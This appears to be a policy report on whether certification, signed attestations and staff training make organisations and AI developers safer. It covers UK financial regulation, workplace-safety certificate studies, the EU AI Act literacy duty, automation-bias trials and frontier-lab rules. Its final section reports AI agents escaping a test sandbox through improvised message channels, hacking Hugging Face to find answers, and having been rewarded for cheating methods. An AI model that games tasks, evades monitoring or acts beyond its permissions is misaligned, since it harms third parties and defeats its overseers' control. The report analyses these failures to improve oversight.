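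Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers financial firms, applies personal responsibility further down the hierarchy. Frost's *FCA and Treasury consult on senior managers regime reform* lists its three parts as the senior managers regime, the certification regime and the conduct rules. Regulators approve the most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm itself must certify every year that other staff whose jobs could do significant harm are fit for their roles.

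An employer knows things about its staff that an exam body does not, such as whether they ignored a warning last month. But it has a reason to keep certifying a profitable trader. If a bank certifies all 500 of its relevant staff every year, outsiders can't tell whether all 500 are fit or the bank didn't check. They would learn more from how many people the bank refused to certify, and why.

Much of the feedback on the British regime comes from the firms it covers. They consider it broadly effective but unnecessarily burdensome, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026). Their praise deserves some weight because they want fewer rules, although they are partly judging their own conduct. The regulators also publish figures on how quickly they decide applications. In 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported that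 it had decided 99.7% within the three-month deadline. This figure is useful to applicants but, like a course's completion rate, it is little evidence of how people behave.

The government and regulators are now making the regime lighter. In April 2026 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, relaxed several requirements, including some on criminal record checks and the certification regime. Most of the FCA's changes took effect on 24 April (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026). The wider aim is to halve the regime's burden while keeping individuals accountable (HFW, *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, 2026).

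The next phase could change annual certification. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026), the Treasury plans to remove the certification regime, including the yearly renewal, from primary legislation so that regulators can consider a more proportionate approach. That requires a new law, and the government included a bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. If regulators drop the yearly renewal, British finance will depend more on naming the people in charge and less on certifying the staff below them.

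### Do safety certificates make workplaces safer?

OHSAS 18001 is a standard for how an organisation manages health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it covers management procedures, and an outside auditor checks them. Workplaces record injuries, so researchers can check whether certified workplaces have fewer of them.

A simple comparison would mislead them if safer workplaces are more likely to seek a certificate. In this invented example, each group has 10,000 workers:

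| Invented workplaces | Injuries before | Injuries after |
|---|---|---|
| Became certified | 400 | 288 |
| Never certified | 600 | 540 |

Afterwards, the certified group had 47% fewer injuries than the uncertified group, but it already had a third fewer before. Injuries at the uncertified workplaces fell by 10%. If injuries in the certified group had fallen by the same percentage, it would have had 360. It had 288, so the certificate reduced injuries by 20%. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the changes in two groups instead of their final levels.

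Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, studied certification data from 1995 to 2016 and government injury records for US workplaces. They found that OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard, attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They also estimated that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases leading to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. Both findings are good news for a customer choosing a supplier, but only the second is relevant to a company wondering whether certification will make it safer.

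As with the diversity programmes, something else may explain part of the result, such as a new safety manager who both applies for the certificate and prevents accidents.

A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found no improvement after certification. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. Severe accidents were already 14% less common at the adopters two years before certification. Three years after it, the difference was practically the same, at 15%.

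Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the adopters may have become safer while preparing for the audit, in which case certification helped before the certificate's official date. The two studies also counted different outcomes, since the American one covered all recorded injuries and illnesses. Denmark also exempted certified workplaces from visits by the labour inspectorate, so audits may have partly replaced inspections rather than added to them.

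The type of work may also matter. In Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, compared 346 firms certified under a provincial programme with 310 similar firms. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more at the certified firms. But the benefit appeared only in construction, mostly at larger firms, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that selection may explain part of it. Certification might do less for AI than for construction, because the hazards and precautions on building sites are well known, while people still disagree about those for AI.

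### Good procedures and weak prevention

The same four Danish researchers and a colleague had earlier studied what certified workplaces do. In *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed managers and employee representatives about procedures, such as management reviews and risk assessments, and prevention, meaning practical measures such as safety instructions or reducing physical risks. The table counts a workplace as weak if it scored in the range of the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

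| | 630 certified workplaces | 1,917 uncertified workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Good procedures, good prevention | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Good procedures, weak prevention | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Weak procedures, good prevention | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Weak procedures, weak prevention | 6.5% | 24.7% |

Of the certified workplaces, 93 had good procedures but not good prevention. Madsen and colleagues see this as a sign of decoupling, where workplaces adopt formal procedures without putting them into practice, possibly to look respectable to outsiders. Another 41 were weak on both, so the auditors apparently failed to find or correct some poor performers.

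Still, the certificate does not seem to have caused the decoupling, which was about as common at uncertified workplaces. Among workplaces with good procedures, prevention was weak at 18% of the certified ones and 25% of the others. The certificate is also useful to customers, since one who knows only that a supplier is certified can lower the estimated chance of weak prevention from 40% to 21%. The true figure for certified suppliers could be higher than 21%, because people were describing their own workplaces and nobody checked their answers.

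The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether certification improved anything. Certified workplaces scored no better on risk assessments, probably because Danish law requires every workplace to carry them out. The largest difference was in how far managers made safety part of their other decisions. Certified workplaces scored 87 out of 100 on this measure, and the others scored 60. An AI company that wants more than paperwork from an audit could similarly start by making safety results part of the decision to launch.

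### Four conditions for an informative attestation

These cases suggest that an attestation tells outsiders something only if it meets four conditions:

1. The claim is specific enough to be false.
2. The signer is able to know whether it is true.
3. Somebody else checks it.
4. The signer or the company loses something if it is wrong.

The oath experiments give only tentative support for the first condition. The second matters because, under sub-certification, an executive may be signing for facts that 20 other people reported. The Danish workplaces show that a check can help without catching everyone, and that it has to cover what people do as well as what they write down.

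The last two conditions work together. Suppose a false statement would bring a company $2 million in extra sales. If outsiders check 5% of such statements and always detect a false one, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when the fine is more than $40 million:

$2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million

If they check half of the statements, a fine of just over $4 million is enough. More frequent checks are probably better for AI, because a small company may be unable to pay a $40 million fine and a court may be unwilling to impose one.

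Punishing signers only for statements they knew to be false can also give them a reason not to check whether their statements are true. An attestation should therefore describe what the signer did to check, so that anyone who signs without doing those checks is knowingly making a false statement.

### Testing an AI attestation

Suppose a company sells a model that helps hospital emergency departments decide which patients to see first. Its chief technology officer signs a statement that says, "We develop our AI responsibly and follow industry best practice." A hospital asks for a better statement, and the company provides a new one, which says that a particular version of the model missed 10 of 500 emergencies among patients over 75 in a test on records from six hospitals that supplied no training data.

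| Condition | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | No; almost any company could sign it | Yes; anyone with the records can count the missed emergencies |
| Signer able to know | No; the officer cannot vouch for every project | Yes; the engineer who ran the test signs, along with the manager who can stop the release |
| Check | None | An outside assessor repeats the test on records the company has never seen |
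| Cost of being wrong | None in practice, because nobody could prove it false | The company refunds the hospital, and both signers lose their bonuses |

The second statement could also change how the company works, because it gives the manager a personal reason to ask about older patients before the release and gives an engineer who finds a problem a reason to report it. Under the first statement, neither would lose anything by staying silent.

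Even the second statement leaves plenty of doubt. Ten misses in 500 cases is a rate of 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. If the hospital can accept no more than 3%, it needs a larger test. The result also applies only to the version tested, so an update would need a new signature.

The company might also choose a claim that is true, easy to check and not very important. It could report the miss rate for patients over 75 and leave out children, for whom it has hardly any records. The hospital should therefore decide what the statement must cover, after asking its own doctors which mistakes would do the most harm. AI companies could be similarly selective in the statements they publish about their own testing.

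## The EU's AI literacy duty: training required by law for developers and deployers

Certificates and signed declarations are mostly voluntary in AI, but EU law requires staff training. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required developers (which it calls "providers") and deployers to take measures on AI literacy, which it defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The duty covers both a company that builds medical AI software and a shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts.

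An amendment weakened the duty in July 2026. A stricter rule, which requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have authority as well as training, will start in December 2027 at the earliest. Both rules are based on the assumption that training helps people deal with an AI system's mistakes. Trials of short, general training give little support for this, though a longer course that included practice had better results.

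### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

The original Article 4, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), required companies to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Those others include freelancers, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act Update* (2025). The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed dropping this duty and having public authorities encourage companies instead. Parliament and the national governments kept a milder duty on companies.

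| Version of Article 4 | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2 February 2025 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as best they can |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and national governments | Encourage developers and deployers to train their staff |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Developers and deployers, with help from the Commission and national governments | Take measures to support the development of literacy |

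The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but explicitly doesn't require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Companies must still take into account what their staff already know, where they will use the AI, and whom it will affect. The change took effect three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

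Lawyers distinguish between a duty of result, which a company meets only by achieving an outcome, and a duty of effort, which it meets by making a proper attempt. A hypothetical recruitment agency trains all 20 of its recruiters to use a tool that ranks job applicants, but six of them still believe afterwards that the tool can't discriminate against women because it never sees an applicant's sex. The agency has failed a duty of result, however good the course was, but it has met a duty of effort if the course was a reasonable attempt.

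The original Article 4 fell between a duty of result and a duty of effort. It set a target of "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but the phrase "to their best extent" excused companies that tried and fell short. The new version is clearly a duty of effort and no longer specifies a level to aim for. Under the original, an authority could have asked whether having six misinformed recruiters out of 20 was good enough. Now it can ask whether the course suited the recruiters and their work, which is still useful, but it can answer that without finding out what anyone learned.

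### What the Commission accepts as proof

The Commission's 2025 guidance on Article 4, which predates the amendment, sets no fixed syllabus. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, the Commission expects a programme at least to give staff a general understanding of AI, and to reflect whether the company develops or deploys AI and how risky its systems are. The company should then fit the training to its staff's technical skills and the setting in which they use AI.

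Companies don't need certificates, since internal records of training are enough. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Provides Guidance on AI Literacy Requirement* (2025) describes a webinar at which a Commission representative encouraged companies to keep such records and said they should train staff who use off-the-shelf tools for simple jobs, such as drafting marketing scripts. If a contractor's employees operate the system, the company can train them itself or write the requirement into the contract, according to the National Law Review.

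A company therefore can't justify paying for the AIGP by saying that Article 4 requires it. It could file the certificates as evidence, but a general exam doesn't cover the company's own systems, which the guidance emphasizes. The recruitment agency would do better to spend an afternoon training its staff on its ranking tool.

Records have the same weakness as completion rates, since the agency's file could look the same whether six recruiters misunderstood the tool or none did. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* advises companies to record who took the training, when, what it covered and how the company assessed their understanding. MuchSkills has a commercial interest in record-keeping, but the last item is good advice, because it is the only one that could reveal the recruiters' misunderstanding.

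The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board has to recommend common objectives. Both bodies could use these to encourage companies to check what staff can do. If the examples are mostly slide decks and attendance lists, companies will probably copy those.

### Who enforces the duty

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. They gained this power in early August 2026, a year and a half after the duty took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* notes that private enforcement was possible before then.

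Penalties depend on national law, so the same failure could cost a company more in one country than in another. Under the amended Act, countries can use fines, warnings and other non-monetary measures, and they must consider whether a small company can afford the penalty. The authorities have had their powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strict they will be or whether they will look beyond a company's training log.

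### Less paperwork or more box-ticking?

Parliament and the Council explain the change in the amending law's preamble, arguing that a strict duty doesn't suit every kind of company and adds to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. They write that AI literacy should be a priority for companies "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

The concern about small firms is reasonable. Suppose a consultant charges €2,000 to write and document a training plan. The plan costs €2 per employee at a firm of 1,000 people, but €333 per employee at a six-person bakery that may use AI only to write adverts. The bakery's owner also could not know what "a sufficient level" meant, and might have paid for a course mainly to be safe. Under the new text, the owner can be fairly confident that an hour reviewing the chatbot's common mistakes is enough.

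The argument that companies should care about literacy anyway is weaker. Deng and colleagues found that companies often put building and releasing products ahead of responsible AI. Firms that already take training seriously didn't need the stricter duty, and the others now have less reason to go beyond an annual video. An annual course of that kind showed no clear benefit against phishing at the San Diego hospital system. If authorities accept such a course without examining it, companies could use it as a legal defense under Article 4, much as employers have used harassment training in US courts.

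However, the old wording didn't prevent token compliance either. The Commission already accepted internal records, which a company could fill with attendance lists. So the amendment has probably saved small firms less work, and weakened public protection less, than it seems to have. Its main harm may be inside companies. A compliance officer who wanted a bigger training budget could once tell the board that the law required a sufficient level of literacy, and that argument is now much harder to make.

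At the Commission's webinar, companies described combining courses from outside vendors with training on the AI systems they built or used. This approach is sensible, but companies that agree to speak at such an event are probably more diligent than most, so it is difficult to judge from their accounts what companies in general have done.

### The stricter rule for people who oversee high-risk systems

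The Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 14 requires developers to build the systems so that overseers can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The 2026 amendment didn't change the wording of either article.

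Article 26 does more than Article 4 to connect training to safer systems. It requires a particular person to oversee the risky decision, and that person must be competent as well as trained and have the power to act. At the recruitment agency, a recruiter who has taken an Article 4 course may suspect that the tool ranks older applicants too low and still have to follow its ranking. An overseer under Article 26 should be able to set the ranking aside without first persuading a manager.

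A company could still satisfy the rule on paper by writing "authority to override" into a job description. An inspector could test this by asking how often the overseer has overridden the tool. If an overseer has reviewed 5,000 rankings and changed none, either the tool is extremely good or the overseer isn't really checking its output.

The rule was due to apply to systems like the ranking tool from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Parliament and the Council blame delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

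Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. If the agency buys its tool in the summer of 2027 and the developer never makes a significant change, the agency may never be required to have a competent overseer for it. However, developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

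### Trials that compared different training

People who use automated systems tend to rely on them too much and discount information that contradicts them, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. The best way to test whether training reduces it is to train a random half of a group, give everyone some wrong advice from the AI system, and compare how often the two halves follow it.

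*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write good prompts. About half of the 758 consultants then worked on a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong.

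| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants who received the overview did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. A simple calculation from the group sizes puts the overview's effect between about one percentage point better and 22 points worse. These consultants also worked fastest and wrote the most coherent answers, so a manager would have had little reason to suspect that more of their work was wrong.

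*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interview notes. The overview taught people to get more out of the AI rather than to check it. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, people who received the overview did slightly better work. A company could list such a course in its Article 4 records and still be no better at catching errors.

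Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably solve this case. People who check them now have to catch rarer mistakes, and may find it harder to stay alert when the AI is nearly always right.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a second trial, which did teach people about AI's limits. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its risks and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

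Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant. Adding both kinds of mistake gives the average number of puzzles on which each group misjudged the advice:

Longer text: 4 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.37 = 3.4

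Short description: 4 × 0.56 + 4 × 0.19 = 3.0

The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. When students in either group rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one only 22 times out of 69, little better than guessing. Catching an AI's error takes some knowledge of the subject, which a course about AI doesn't provide.

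The sample of thirty-six students was very small, and they spent only about four minutes on the longer text. Puppart and Aru excluded five people who had rushed through it, which if anything should have made the text look more effective. They cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice, so the evidence is mixed. On average, the trained students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so an employer relying on a satisfaction survey would have been pleased with the text.

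General warnings have also failed to help in other research. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau, in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes a study in which sixty people ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Their mistakes carried over into the assistant's advice, which made both the advice and their final rankings worse. This is a form of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to go along with its user. Training users to write prompts made the assistant less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but their errors still affected its advice.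 Everyone received some kind of training, so the study can't show how people would have done with none.

More practice may help. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop where they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information.

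| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked important information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using such a prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. But which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and skills didn't reliably predict how they behaved.

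### Trained doctors who followed bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training, much more than in any of the other trials. The training included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

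Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six patients, only three of whom came with bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors cost about 28 points on each patient they affected:

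14 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because the researchers randomised the errors but not the training. The course halved the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 56 points on the same patients, but made no difference if they would have lost 28. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to comparable untrained doctors.

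Subject expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. They also spent less time looking at the missed cancers. Like the trial in Pakistan, the study shows skilled people making mistakes but doesn't test whether a course helps.

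Training about one system's weaknesses may work better than general warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. A recruiter who knows that her agency's AI tool undervalues people returning from parental leave can check those applicants first. If she has only heard that AI can be biased, she must check every ranking or guess which ones to doubt. Staff can't learn about such a weakness from an outside exam, so the agency would need the developer's test results and its own record of the tool's mistakes.

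## Frontier AI companies in 2026: certificates, named responsibilities and enforced limits

The EU's AI literacy duty also covers the companies that train the most capable AI models. Newer rules specifically for these companies deal with safety plans, incident reports and named responsibilities, but don't require any employee to hold a certificate.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Better training might have changed some of their decisions, but others depended on budgets, rules about who must stop a test, and software that could detect the problem. OpenAI's August summary of its reforms lists many new limits on its models but no new courses for its staff.

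### Which companies are certified, and for what

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy. CEPA considers the certificate valuable to nervous corporate customers, even though it doesn't guarantee how any particular system behaves.

The certificates differ in scope. Google Cloud's page on ISO/IEC 42001 lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, while Microsoft's lists only two versions of Copilot. OpenAI says its certificate covers its consumer and business products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. Anthropic publishes the certificate itself, so customers can read exactly what it covers.

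Google also notes that the standard doesn't require specific AI controls. In principle, a company could therefore decide that internal tests need less monitoring than products, document its reasons, and pass the audit.

Anthropic received its certificate in early 2025. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The certificate may still be useful, since the audit may have prevented other problems, and studies of workplace safety certificates disagree about whether they reduce accidents. But a customer shouldn't take it as evidence that a company can contain its models.

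OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety plan it publishes to comply with California and EU rules, names ISO 42001 as one of several influences. The only staff training it mentions is meant to protect against insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model. OpenAI screens its employees and contractors and trains them regularly, but the framework doesn't describe the training or mention any personal certificates.

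### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest developers can afford. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the news site TensorFeed. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

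Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators brought New York's law closer to California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* sets out the main duties under the New York law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
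| Reports on new models | Required | Required |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days | Report to the Department of Financial Services, normally within 72 hours |
| Certificates for staff | Not required | Not required |

A published framework works much like a signed declaration. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A single fine of that size would not deter the company in the earlier example, whose false statement brings in $2 million of extra sales, even if it were certain to be caught.

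SB 53 may do more for safety by protecting employees. The law bars companies from punishing staff who work on critical risks for reporting serious dangers. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously, and must give the person who reported monthly updates on what they are doing about it. These rules give employees a safer way to raise a danger and make it harder for managers to ignore, whether or not the employee has passed an exam.

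### What the EU code asks about a company's culture

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals in more detail with how a company is run. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter has ten commitments, and Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Companies must first say who oversees their handling of these risks, who owns and manages the risks, and who supports and monitors that work. Another group checks whether the whole arrangement is adequate and reports to the board or another independent body. The company must then give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

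Commitment 8 also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and lists signs that they have one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and understand the framework.
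- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells staff every year how it protects whistleblowers, and it doesn't retaliate against them.

The list does not include staff certificates. The survey covers what staff know, but most of the other signs are about whether people use that knowledge and how the company responds.

Companies could still meet these measures superficially. Staff may give a survey the answers their managers want, and a company can count a report as "acted upon" when it has only replied to it. A better measure would be how many reports led the company to change or stop something, with a few examples that an outsider could check.

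The statement of responsibility in OpenAI's framework is general. It makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland responsible for the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator can use these assignments to identify which company to fine, but they don't specify who may stop a test, which engineers need to know.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older internal safety policy, is clearer about releases. In the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group's experts can therefore advise the people in charge, but can't block a release themselves.

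### How a test at OpenAI led to a real attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some agents stuck on hard tasks found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers.

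About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. No human had told them to attack anyone, and OpenAI was unaware of the hack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

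OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios make it possible to follow what people knew and decided:

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
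| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an outage, and later rebuilt the affected service |
| By 8 July | Evaluations had resumed, and agents were exchanging messages again |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to begin stopping the evaluation, and they connected the activity to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

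The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. But stopping the evaluation that day might only have delayed the attack. When the security team repaired the system in early July, the agents soon found another way to communicate. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, so they fixed a technical fault without dealing with the behaviour behind it.

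### Which decisions could better training have changed?

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that some early signals should have triggered a faster response, but doesn't say how the staff involved had been trained. The judgments in this table are therefore inferences from the published timeline.

| Decision | Could training have changed it? | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw the agents' behaviour, but its significance didn't reach the people who led the July response | Perhaps, if staff had learned which behaviour to report and to whom | A rule on when to escalate |
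| 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Perhaps, if they had practised with similar alerts | A rule that makes pausing the default |
| Early July: evaluations resumed after repairs | Probably not, without the information from May | Someone who had to approve the restart |
| Before the tests: OpenAI left out safeguards it used elsewhere | Possibly, since it thought other work was riskier | Computing power, and the authority to spend it |
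| 10 to 12 July: nobody stopped the attack | No, because nobody knew about it | Automatic monitoring |

This is easier to see in hindsight. On-call staff may deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and Axios doesn't report how serious this one looked at the time.

Training might have helped most with the design of the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and some may have had no solution. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI now wants its models to recognise impossible tasks and stop safely. A designer who knew how agents behave when they are stuck might have built that in from the start. Studying for a general exam like the AIGP would be unlikely to teach such specialised knowledge.

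The agents had also learned bad habits during training. OpenAI found that some had been rewarded after using methods they weren't supposed to use, such as copying an answer instead of working it out. The few people who decide what a model is rewarded for can therefore affect the behaviour of every agent that runs on it. A company that can afford only one good course should probably give it to those people.

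Technical limits seem to have mattered more than any decision by the on-call staff. In a test built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. No course described so far had an effect nearly as large. The comparison comes from OpenAI and applies to one kind of test, but it suggests the company already had a strong safeguard and hadn't switched it on.

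OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but they didn't run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitors after studying this incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. An engineer who knew that the evaluation needed monitoring would still have had to persuade someone to approve the extra computing power. The interview studies found that AI staff often lack the authority to commit such resources themselves.

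### Rules that make stopping the default

After the incident, OpenAI changed what staff must do about severe alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Such a rule changes what training is good for. In an invented example, a company gets 100 severe alerts a year, and five of them are real:

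| | Real dangers stopped | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use their judgment, before training | 3 of 5 | 10 |
| Staff use their judgment, after training | 4 of 5 | 5 |
| Staff must pause unless they can rule out danger, before training | 5 of 5 | 25 |
| Staff must pause unless they can rule out danger, after training | 5 of 5 | 10 |

Without the rule, staff stop one more real danger after training than before it. With the rule, they stop all five even before training, as long as they never dismiss a real danger by mistake, and training reduces the number of needless pauses by 15. Fewer needless pauses also help safety, because managers are more likely to drop a rule that keeps interrupting work for no reason.

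In August, OpenAI also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. A certified employee could have recommended these pauses, but only senior leaders could accept the delays, which OpenAI says came at great cost.

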